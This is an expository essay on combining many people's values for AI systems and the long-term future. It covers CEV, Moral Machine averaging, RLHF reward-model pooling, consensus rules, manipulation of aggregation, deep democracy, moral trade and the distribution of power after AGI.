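The main reply is that excluding other people's values would give everyone a reason to finish their own AI first. The commenter who makes this point thinks the mistakes made in such a race would matter far more than almost any small difference in values. Suppose a minority gives a score of 100 to full control, 30 to a compromise, 10 to control by others, and 0 to a disaster that leaves nothing. If it has a 5% chance of winning a race that carries no risk of disaster, its expected score is 0.05 × 100 +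 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, about half what it would get from the compromise. Any risk of disaster would lower that score further.

This argument doesn't work for everyone. If a minority believes that both the compromise and control by others would fill space with suffering, it might score each at −50. The race is then worth −42.5, which is better than the compromise because the race might end in a disaster that leaves nothing. Other people would have to offer better terms, perhaps by giving up the simulations that the minority fears most, which might be a small sacrifice for them. In an update from 2013–14, Tomasik said that he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise in general, because cooperating means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing. He was still apprehensive about what CEV might conclude.

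### Excluding hostile values

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes extrapolating the volition of only a small, distinguished group, such as Nobel Prize winners. Its author expects them to be kinder on average than humanity as a whole and to agree with each other more, so the AI could more easily reach a clear result. Scanning a few brains would also be more practical than scanning seven billion. The author considers the unfairness to everyone else trivial compared with the happiness and suffering at stake.

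Yudkowsky had already objected that programmers who choose people for their wisdom or kindness are taking over the world by proxy, and that nobody would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do this. The author replies that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole, while Nobel Prize winners would be better. Many people would agree, but al-Qaeda's programmers would defend their own choice in the same way. A commenter adds that prizewinners stand out mainly for their intelligence, which CEV would give everyone, and that there is little reason to expect great scientists to have better moral character. A small group would agree more, but partly because it leaves people out, and a worldview held by one person in a million would probably have nobody to represent it.

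Yudkowsky's own safeguard starts with everyone. He imagines that 90% of extrapolated people would happily own artificial people as slaves, and would gain so much from this that even a strong minority could not stop them in a parliament. To deal with this possibility, he suggests the following procedure:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV but does not act on it.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the result. They cannot change it.
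3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result.
4. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people think again.

Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the third step, because someone who would impose her will on others without caring about them has little ground to complain when they exclude that part of her. Her other wishes still count, whereas a person not chosen under the selective proposal has no influence at all. Because the contributors vote as their extrapolated selves, they should also be less likely to reject a good future merely because it shocks them, as ancient Greeks might if they saw a future without glorious deaths in battle.

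The filter would probably remove people who want to create a hell for everyone else, as well as a majority that hurts others because it doesn't care about them. It might not remove someone who cares about other people but believes that sinners deserve eternal punishment. The sinners would then depend on the contributors to reject the result. The contributors are also the only safeguard against the outcome Tomasik worries about. A person can care about every other human and still want to fill new planets with wild animals, so the filter might not remove that wish, and contributors who shared it would have no reason to vote against it.

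## AI systems trained on many people's judgments

Coherent extrapolated volition is only a proposal, but developers already combine people's current judgements. An early attempt used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues described in 2018. Millions of people around the world chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. For instance, a self-driving car could hit a barrier and kill several young passengers, or hit two elderly pedestrians on a crossing.

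In the same year, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn these answers into a rule for cars. Their method describes each outcome with a list of numbers, such as how many people survive. It estimates how much weight a person gives to each number from the choices she makes. Her score for an outcome is found by multiplying each number by her weight for it and adding the results. The method then averages everyone's weights, and the car picks the outcome that scores higher under the average weights.

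### Averaging a majority and a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how this average treats a minority. They assume that the population has two groups, that the members of each group all agree with one another, and that the minority is a share α of the population. They also assume that each group's weights form an arrow of length 1 and that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. They calculate how often the average sides with the minority when the two groups disagree.

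Suppose the majority cares only about how many people survive, and the minority only about whether those people were obeying traffic rules. The two arrows are perpendicular, and the groups disagree in half of all cases. If the minority is 25% of the population, the average gives survival three times as much weight as obeying the rules, so when the groups disagree, the minority wins only if the outcomes differ more than three times as much in obeying the rules as in survival. The average arrow points arctan(1/3), or about 18.4°, away from the majority's, so the minority wins 18.4/90, or about 20%, of the cases where the groups disagree.

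The same calculation for other angles gives these results for a 25% minority:

| Angle between the groups' arrows | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 24.6% |
| 90° | 20.5% |
| 150° | 8.8% |
| 180° | 0% |

Feffer and colleagues found that the minority wins less often than its share of the population would suggest, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

When the arrows are perpendicular, counting cases makes the average look worse than it is, because the minority wins the cases that matter most to it relative to the majority. If we weight each contested case by the minority's stake in it, the minority gets its way on about 32% of the total, which is more than its share. Averaging weights responds to stakes because it is a form of the utilitarian sum. When the arrows are 150° apart, the figure is only about 7%, because the groups want nearly opposite things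 and most disputes matter about equally to both.

People might also misreport their preferences. In the example, the majority could pretend that it would rather save people who break the rules, tilting its arrow 19.5° away from the minority's. The average would then point exactly where the majority truly wants it, and the minority would win none of the contested cases. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. If each group settles on one report and neither can do better by changing it, the majority wins every contested case. When the groups are nearly opposed and nearly equal in size, no such pair of reports exists.

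This result assumes that people know how large the groups are and where the average lies. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to find this out, but a lobby would have a reason to if it expected its answers to control every car on the road.

Two alternatives resist this kind of misreporting better but have other faults. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every contested case, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives the minority its proportional share on average and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it lets one person's views decide for everyone.

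The United States now ranks patients waiting for donated lungs by a weighted score. Officials set the weights by asking stakeholders to compare patients' attributes and combining their answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that people should instead compare the overall results of a policy, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplants. They asked participants about 40 questions each, estimated each person's weights and combined them. Judged by the combined weights, the current American policy for hearts achieves 66% of what would be possible with perfect hindsight, and the researchers' policy achieves 95%. These figures do not measure how well either policy serves participants whose own weights are far from the combined ones.

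### What pooled comparisons hide

Language models also learn from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters choose between pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

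1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 2, it is 88%.

The reward model learns one set of scores for all raters. If 70% of them always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, it learns the same scores as it would if every rater picked A 70% of the time.

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on preferences that depend on something the model does not observe, such as the rater's culture. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, summarises their finding that the pooled scores are equivalent to a Borda count, which can give first place to an option that harms a minority. The two are equivalent because fitting the formula adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, the answers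 that win the most comparisons get the highest scores.

Suppose raters compare three jokes, and each joke's score is the sum of its win rates against the others. Joke A mocks people's accents, B is harmless and C is dull. Most raters (70%) rank them A, B, C. The other 30% find A degrading and rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it scores 1.4. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, so it scores 1.3, and A comes first. If the developers then add joke D, which everyone likes slightly less than B but more than C, A's score rises to 2.1 and B's to 2.3. B now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

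Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities, and A is 2 units better than B for 70% of raters but 10 units worse for the other 30%. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 62% of the comparisons. But B would give people 1.6 units more utility on average. If A were 1,000 units worse for the second group, it would still win about 62%, because that group already rejects A almost every time. Unless utilities have an upper limit, pooled training can fall short of the best average utility by any amount.

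Nash Learning from Human Feedback is one way to avoid a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this method treats training as a game between two models and looks for the model with the best worst-case chance of being preferred to a rival. It can handle majorities that form a cycle, and adding joke D would not affect its choice between A and B. But the worst case is a strong rival model, so the method does not guard against serving a group of users badly. Since 70% of raters prefer A to each of the other jokes, the trained model would always tell A.

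*AllotNet* instead learns several sets of weights and uses observed characteristics to set how much each one counts. This can stop a reward model from averaging different cultures' priorities into a rule that none of them holds. The approach is most useful when different users can get different answers, but an aid agency with one budget still has to combine the cultures' priorities.

### Training for the worst-served group

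Developers can also apply maximin to groups of users. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is doing worst.

The first difficulty is identifying the worst-served group. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of a group's scores doesn't change the formula's predictions. Suppose Group 1 scores two answers at 3 and 1, and Group 2 scores them at 0 and 2. Maximin selects the second answer, whose lowest score is 1. If we add 5 to Group 2's scores, they become 5 and 7, and maximin selects the first answer, whose lowest score is 3. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot identify the worst-served group. Developers could measure each group's gain over an older model's answers, but they would need to justify that starting point, as with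 the fallback in Nash's theory.

Maximin can also leave other groups much worse off. Suppose a change would raise the reward of 2% of users from 1 to 1.1 and lower everyone else's from 8 to 2. Under maximin, the change is an improvement, although the average reward falls from 7.86 to 1.98. Giving the worse off a milder priority would avoid this result, but it would still require comparable scores.

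*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) allows a limited comparison of these rules. The researchers trained a language model to write statements that small groups could agree on. British participants, in groups of four or five, wrote short opinions on political questions. The language model drafted 16 statements, and a reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft. The researchers used the α family of formulas (see the discussion of prioritarianism), which runs from the average to maximin, to combine the predictions for each draft, and selected the draft with the highest result.

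Participants preferred the statements that maximised average agreement over those from language models without this training more than 70% of the time, and over the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person was more likely to dissent, so the statements reflected the opinions they were based on.

But changing α made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the most dissenting member's agreement. This may be because α only affected the choice among 16 drafts, and one model wrote them all from the same opinions. If the drafts were similar, no rule for choosing among them could have helped the dissenter much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about methods that use maximin to train the language model itself.

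In one example, three people discussed lowering speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and the other two were mostly content with the current ones. The statement said that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how driving fast affects pollution. It reflected the dissenter's reasons but did not include the lower limits they wanted.

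### Moving the consensus towards dissenters

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use a different adjustable rule. They look for the consensus *c* that minimises

(w₁|x₁ − c|^p + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|^p)^(1/p),

where x₁ is the first person's position, w₁ is her weight, and so on. A larger *p* makes large disagreements count for more. Suppose nine people rate the importance of tradition at 2 and one rates it at 10, all with equal weight:

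| *p* | Consensus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4 |
| ∞ | 6 |

At *p* = 1 the rule picks the median, so the dissenter has no influence. At *p* = 2 it picks the mean. When *p* is infinite, it picks the midpoint between the two most extreme positions, so the nine people have no more influence than one of them would have alone.

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the rule to survey data from 34 European countries. In the table below, a number above 0.5 means that the consensus ranks religiosity above permissiveness:

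| *p* | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Large countries such as Germany and France prefer permissiveness, so it ranks first when countries are weighted by population and *p* is 1 or 2. As *p* increases, the consensus moves towards Georgia, the most extreme country, which scores 0.94, and when *p* is infinite, population makes no difference.

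Lera-Leri and colleagues call the infinite case egalitarian and compare it with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The comparison is misleading, because the rule measures how far people's opinions are from the consensus, not how badly off they are. The consensus from the same data also includes a judgement, scored from −1 to 1, of whether parenthood by same-sex couples promotes permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, the score falls from 0.187 at *p* = 1 to −0.077 when *p* is infinite. Giving more weight to the most dissenting countries turns the consensus against same-sex couples, who are a minority in every country.

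Setting *p* to an extreme can also discard most of the information. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the views of 795 people in a Dutch municipality on five values relevant to energy policy. When *p* was infinite, all five values tied for third place, the middle of the ranking. They also combined people's views on which values supported which policies. At *p* = 1, the consensus included no links between values and policies because none had majority support, although 45% of participants had linked one value to one policy.

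*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends setting *p* to 1 when people largely agree, to infinity when a minority needs special care, and to something in between for other divided populations, though it concedes that the right number is hard to find. Its example of special care is replacing stairs with ramps. But people who use wheelchairs may have much the same values as their neighbours, and in that case a larger *p* does nothing for them. Their claim is strong because they would gain so much from a ramp, which is a reason to give extra weight to their welfare instead of raising *p*.

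In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose letting the people affected help choose *p*. Each person reports how strongly she favours utilitarian or egalitarian principles. The method combines these answers into a single *p*, then uses it to combine everyone's values. In tests with European survey data and some invented preferences about principles, the method did better on measures of representation and fairness when people's principles matched their personal values. The designer still has to decide how to combine the principles. The method averages the results from a range of values of *p*, so whoever picks the range influences the outcome.

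### Overruling a unanimous preference

In 2024, Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to raters' pooled comparisons may score answer B above answer A even though every rater prefers A. Their example uses a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features, as in the Moral Machine proposal.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines why this happens. A linear reward with few weights cannot fit every comparison well, so the fitting process may get a unanimous comparison wrong to do better on disputed ones. This can happen with only two features and four options. If developers limit the size of the weights, it can happen even with a single rater.

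*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes searching only among linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference, which fixes the fault that Ge and colleagues found. Its method can also require the reward to agree with majority preferences when they form no cycle, but this does not protect the 30% of raters who find joke A degrading, since a majority prefers it to every other joke.

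Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that overruling a unanimous preference is sometimes acceptable. They point out that people usually give their moral judgements about simplified scenarios, which leave out circumstances that matter when a machine acts. A robot with little computing power, for example, may predict consequences badly. They would therefore give a moral theory less credence when circumstances make its verdict unreliable.

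In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The country is under blockade, so many diabetics may die without the insulin. One theory, with 60% credence, scores each act by its consequences, giving the left room 1 and the right room 0. The other, with 40% credence, uses rules and calculates consequences only where no rule applies. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient, but it has no rule that covers the insulin. It gives the left room 4 and the right room 3, so both theories score the left room higher.

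Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on the robot's unreliable calculations, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the second theory relies on its rule, so they become about 0.13 and 0.87. The expected scores are then

- left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
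- right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses when we combine the groups. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that the robot's choice may look paradoxical but is not a fault.

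The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice, which depends on where the second theory's scale begins. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, it still ranks the left room 1 point higher, but the totals become 1 for the left and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. The robot could also allow for bad predictions more simply. If it cannot tell how long the blockade will last, saving the insulin should have a lower expected value under both theories. Both might then rank saving the patient higher, and there would be no unanimous preference to overrule.

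### Manipulating the result

Designers of these systems have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people can manipulate each of these decisions. A dishonest designer could count only allies, ask loaded questions or define groups to favor a particular result, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts.

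A subtler designer could try several defensible rules and keep the one whose result she likes. In the European data, with countries weighted by population, a designer who wants religiosity to come first only has to set *p* at 3 instead of 2, and can present the choice as fairness to dissenters.

Other people can manipulate the result by changing the population or its values. In Baum's most extreme example, one country is building a powerful AI that will follow the combined values of everyone alive, and a rival country has spent its money on weapons. The rival can make the AI follow the rival's values by killing everyone in the first country. If the values of AI systems also counted, someone could copy the systems that shared her values.

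Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would be much more numerous today without genocide, and that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. An AI that counts all living people equally will therefore give these concerns less weight than it would have if the genocide had not happened. Baum describes counting people this way as effectively accepting that "might makes right".

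Some ways of changing society's values are good, such as teaching ethics, which changes what people think, and the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed whose views counted. We need a moral standard to tell good influences from bad ones, and Baum argues that it cannot come from society's combined values, because those depend on which influences we allow. He suggests that an AI could mainly maximise the welfare people experience, and follow their combined values where this doesn't reduce welfare much. But someone would still have to choose that standard, and Baum acknowledges that people might manipulate it too, for example by altering how much other beings can feel.

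Most of Baum's examples come from elections and political violence, because few AI systems outside research combined a society's values when he was writing. The examples are good evidence that people will try to manipulate such systems, but not of how often those attempts will succeed. Designers could make the subtler kind of manipulation harder by committing to a rule before they collect answers. They could also publish the results for several rules, as Lera-Leri and colleagues did, so anyone can see when the choice of *p* decides which value comes first.

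## Sharing power widely so that rare worldviews survive

Baum's example of genocide shows that a worldview can lose influence because others killed the people who held it. Other worldviews are rare because they are new, strange or very demanding. If one of these is right, ignoring it could be a very serious mistake, because whoever controls advanced AI may one day decide how to use resources far beyond Earth. Several recent proposals would spread that power among many people so that rare views keep some influence.

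### Deep democracy

Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025) addresses people who want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the thinking humans do, to follow their own values. He gives three reasons they might not try to bring this about: more powerful people may be the ones building it, imposing one's values on everybody is coercive, and a race between people who all tried would destroy a great deal of value. He thinks the next best option is *deep democracy*, in which AGI follows a process that responds to every person's values in full. Quadratic voting and bargaining theory are attempts at the same ideal.

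Deep democracy would let even a view with few supporters shape part of the future, and its influence would grow with the number of supporters and how much they care. Majority rule, by contrast, can let 51% of voters get their way on everything. John adds that deep democracy would hedge against moral error, like a moral parliament with real members.

His last argument is that some outcomes may be astronomically more valuable than others. Suppose one person in 10,000 holds the right values, and resources used her way do a million times as much good as resources used any other way. If she controls a ten-thousandth of the resources, she produces about 100 times as much value as everyone else together, whereas under majority rule she would probably produce nothing.

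In the comments on the post, one critic objected that John had described an aim instead of a system. The critic argued that nobody opposes responding to everyone's values, but any actual procedure has to make trade-offs. Another commenter asked what would happen if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature and the rest cared about neither. John answered that he favours something like Nash bargaining over all of people's values at once. The two groups might agree to spread nature without sentient animals, or the 1% might give up something else in return for better conditions for the animals.

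This answer makes the proposal more definite, but the result still depends on the fallback, as in other cases of Nash bargaining. A commenter who had worked on a moral parliament pointed out that the choice can change if people measure their gains from the worst possible outcome instead of the status quo. John conceded that he had not thought much about this problem, and that a workable method might have to sacrifice someone. The person sacrificed could be someone with a rare view.

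The first critic also pointed out that trade already combines people's preferences in great detail, without a central process. A person with unusual tastes can buy unusual things without winning a vote. But markets respond to what people can pay, so they serve everyone's values only if wealth is spread widely. The critic accepted this and suggested redistributing wealth as an alternative to a new way of voting.

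### Whether people would come to agree

Spreading power would matter less if everyone eventually reached the right values, since even a dictator would then do what was best. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against relying on this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world.

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them. For example, someone who values only pleasure might use advanced technology to create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's desires would see little value in those lives. People have also done very little moral reflection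 so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and persuading others, but chickens can't do either, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Their main argument covers two possibilities. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may not want to act on it even if an AI adviser explains it to them. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same answers. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

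The first half of the argument is weaker than the second, because a patient enough adviser might change what people want. The second half is harder to answer because small differences matter a lot if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore place more hope in a minority that finds the right values and makes deals with everyone else. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

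### Moral trade

In a *moral trade*, people with different moral views make a deal that each considers an improvement. EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, and Paul, whose priorities are the reverse. Greg starts donating to charities that fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each values the other's change more than what he gives up himself.

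MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a much larger trade. Most people might be satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant, prosperous version of the world they know, while a few total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible, no matter where those lives are. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

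This works because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. If both groups valued the billionth galaxy as much as the first, they would have much less to trade. They could still create something they both value, such as beings who are blissful and wise. But even if two groups with equal shares found a perfect combination, each would only double what it could achieve alone. Some groups cannot combine their aims at all. Two believers who want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

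### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this kind of trade to estimate how many people should hold power. It divides powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas" hold the right values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers", by far the most common, are content with the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. If all galaxies are auctioned, the easygoers bid for the near ones, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. In this model, the value of the future is the share that goes to bodhisattvas.

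Suppose that one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *N* powerholders, the chance that at least one belongs to either type is 1 − 0.9998^*N*. If so, the bodhisattvas can expect half of the distant galaxies, because the two types are equally common. The expected value of the future, as a fraction of the maximum, is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.9998^*N*).

The author then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. If one powerholder in 100,000 is a destroyer, we have to multiply the result by 0.99999^*N*, the chance that there are none:

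| Powerholders | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

At first, each additional person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival, adding people no longer raises the expected value, but it still raises the risk of including a destroyer. In this example, the best group size is about 15,000 people.

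Trade produces nearly all of the gain from sharing power widely. If 10,000 people each kept an equal share of the universe and never traded, the bodhisattvas could expect to control 0.01% of it, the same as if one person picked at random ruled alone.

The result also depends on how rare the rivals are. If one powerholder in 100 were a rival, the expected value could never exceed about 1%, however many people shared power. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a rough guess that altruists are only about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in 10,000 has the right altruistic values, such people would then make up about 0.1% of those competing for distant galaxies, compared with 50% in the table.

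The diversity model uses wide ranges for its inputs. An estimated 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives anything from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. The analysis suggests that rivals may be roughly as common, and offers a wild guess that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. Even the lowest rate would mean about 80 destroyers among the eight billion people alive today. However, the analysis treats it as fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because other powerholders could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

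Overall, she estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but she warns that this estimate is very sensitive to her guesses. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, although a small group that seizes power would probably be much more alike. It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. Taking everything into account, she expects the best number to be higher than her models' results.

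People who share power can also influence each other's values. She thinks having even ten or 100 equals who disagree would improve a ruler's reflection, because a lone ruler might hear only from flatterers, human or artificial. A larger group might include someone who uses AI to develop a rare moral view and persuades the others that it contains something they had missed. She expects this benefit to stop growing at around 10,000 people, because a group that size would probably include someone who asks AI to search every known moral view for insights. The rare view would then no longer need a supporter among the powerholders.

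Powerful people might agree to share power because they don't yet know who will win. Moorhouse (writing as finm, 2026) points out in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed share of future resources to a gamble on getting all or nothing. If each has an even chance of winning 100 units and values resources by their square root, the gamble is worth 5 to each side and an equal split is worth about 7.1. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree. But an early deal could bind everyone to terms they would later regret, so Moorhouse suggests limiting how much people can stake and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived. One commenter worried that two powers sharing space might threaten or fight each other, and would prefer a single AI that gives both of them seats in a moral parliament.

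### Goods that everyone values a little

Large groups can also gain from a different kind of deal, even if everyone always wants more resources. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the good *m* times as much as a dollar spent on her own project, where *m* is less than 1. Nobody will pay for the good alone. But if *N* people each contribute a dollar, each loses one unit of value and gains *m* × *N* units, so the deal benefits everyone if *N* is greater than 1/*m*. For example, if *m* is one in a thousand, the deal needs more than 1,000 people.

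Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of herself, and values a galaxy of flourishing people a thousandth as much. Each gets 1 unit of value if they all follow their first preference, but 1,000 if they all create flourishing people.

In another example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. They have personal needs that are cheap to satisfy, and value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. They would spend the money as follows:

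| Who decides | Personal needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power achieves nothing for the shared good here unless people can also act together. That is difficult because each person does best if the others pay. In the galaxy example, a person who breaks the deal gets about 1,001 units instead of 1,000. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused. If 90% were enough, hardly anyone's signature would make a difference, so most people would have little reason to sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour governments that tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for.

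They are less sure that the result holds for other kinds of preference. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, regardless of what the money can achieve. In that case, neither spreading power nor coordinating would change the total. If people want only a limited amount for themselves, a single ruler may even spend more on the shared good, because she has only one person's wants to satisfy first.

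Such deals also do little for rare worldviews. They move resources from what few people value to what many value, and taxes can make a minority pay for goods it doesn't care about. People might not choose the most widely shared good, either. Someone who values her nation's glory 100 times as much as the flourishing of all people would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. A group might also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

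### Threats

Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse see such threats as a serious danger to the compromise they hope for, and stochastic voting faces the same danger.

Even if people rarely carry out their threats, the damage could be large. Suppose people use 99% of all resources to do good and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as each other unit does good. The total value is then 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Extortion may also take resources away from the people with the best values, who are probably less willing to make threats themselves, even if nobody carries out a threat. MacAskill and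 Moorhouse think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably did so. They also say they have not studied the problem in depth.

Majorities can also prevent valuable trades. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably the best things money can buy from a hedonist's point of view.

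### The liberal reply

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Salib reply that writers on the far future have neglected institutions that already exist. They argue that markets under democratic government should manage the future, including the settlement of space. Marx correctly saw that industrial capitalism concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee how property rights, elections and the welfare state would change the outcome.

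Goldstein and Salib doubt that the initial division of resources determines the final one. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous advantages, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They therefore oppose dividing space equally among all people, because collective ownership weakens incentives and very small holdings are expensive to combine. They also see more room for trade than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. If one civilisation specialises in spacecraft engines and another in computing, both can reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range, even if each always wants more.

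They expect democracy to provide public goods because a leader who needs millions of votes can win them more cheaply with goods that benefit everyone than with private favours. Elections let voters correct mistakes, and constitutional rights protect minorities from the majority.

In practice, the two sides have a lot in common. The diversity model relies on an auction, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor want elected governments to levy taxes. They disagree more about what counts as success. Goldstein and Salib mostly measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences, so a market works well by their standard if it gives people what they are willing to pay for. But if the best values are rare, an efficient market may produce very little of what matters most, and someone who holds those values but owns nothing cannot bid for a galaxy. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that permanently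 locking in the wrong values would be more worrying under other theories of welfare.

Comparing expected value provides a good argument against giving up democracy to pursue the best outcome. Suppose a small group with excellent morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and achieving 50% of the possible value, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected result is 10%. A liberal society that is certain to achieve 45% does much better, even though it never reaches 50%.

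Goldstein and Salib also discuss the problem of copied AI systems, which Baum raised too. If each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create a majority for any worldview, however rare it had been. This problem affects deep democracy at least as much as ordinary elections. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the total share of AI votes, or giving no vote to systems that merely carry out their owners' wishes.

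### Whether vicious views would survive too

John promises that whatever a person cares about will have some place in the long-term future. Taken literally, this promise includes cruelty. His argument about rare values also applies to harm. If a few people would use resources to do far more good than everyone else, a few others might use them to do far more harm.

The diversity model understates this danger, because its destroyers can only reduce the value of the future to zero. Suppose the auction also includes sadists, who are a tenth as common as bodhisattvas and use their galaxies to create suffering. If a galaxy of suffering is as bad as a bodhisattva's galaxy is good, the expected value with many powerholders is (1 − 0.1)/2.1, or about 43%. If it is ten times as bad, the expected value is zero, and if it is 20 times as bad, the expected value is negative. People who give priority to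 preventing suffering therefore have much less reason to welcome a wide distribution of power.

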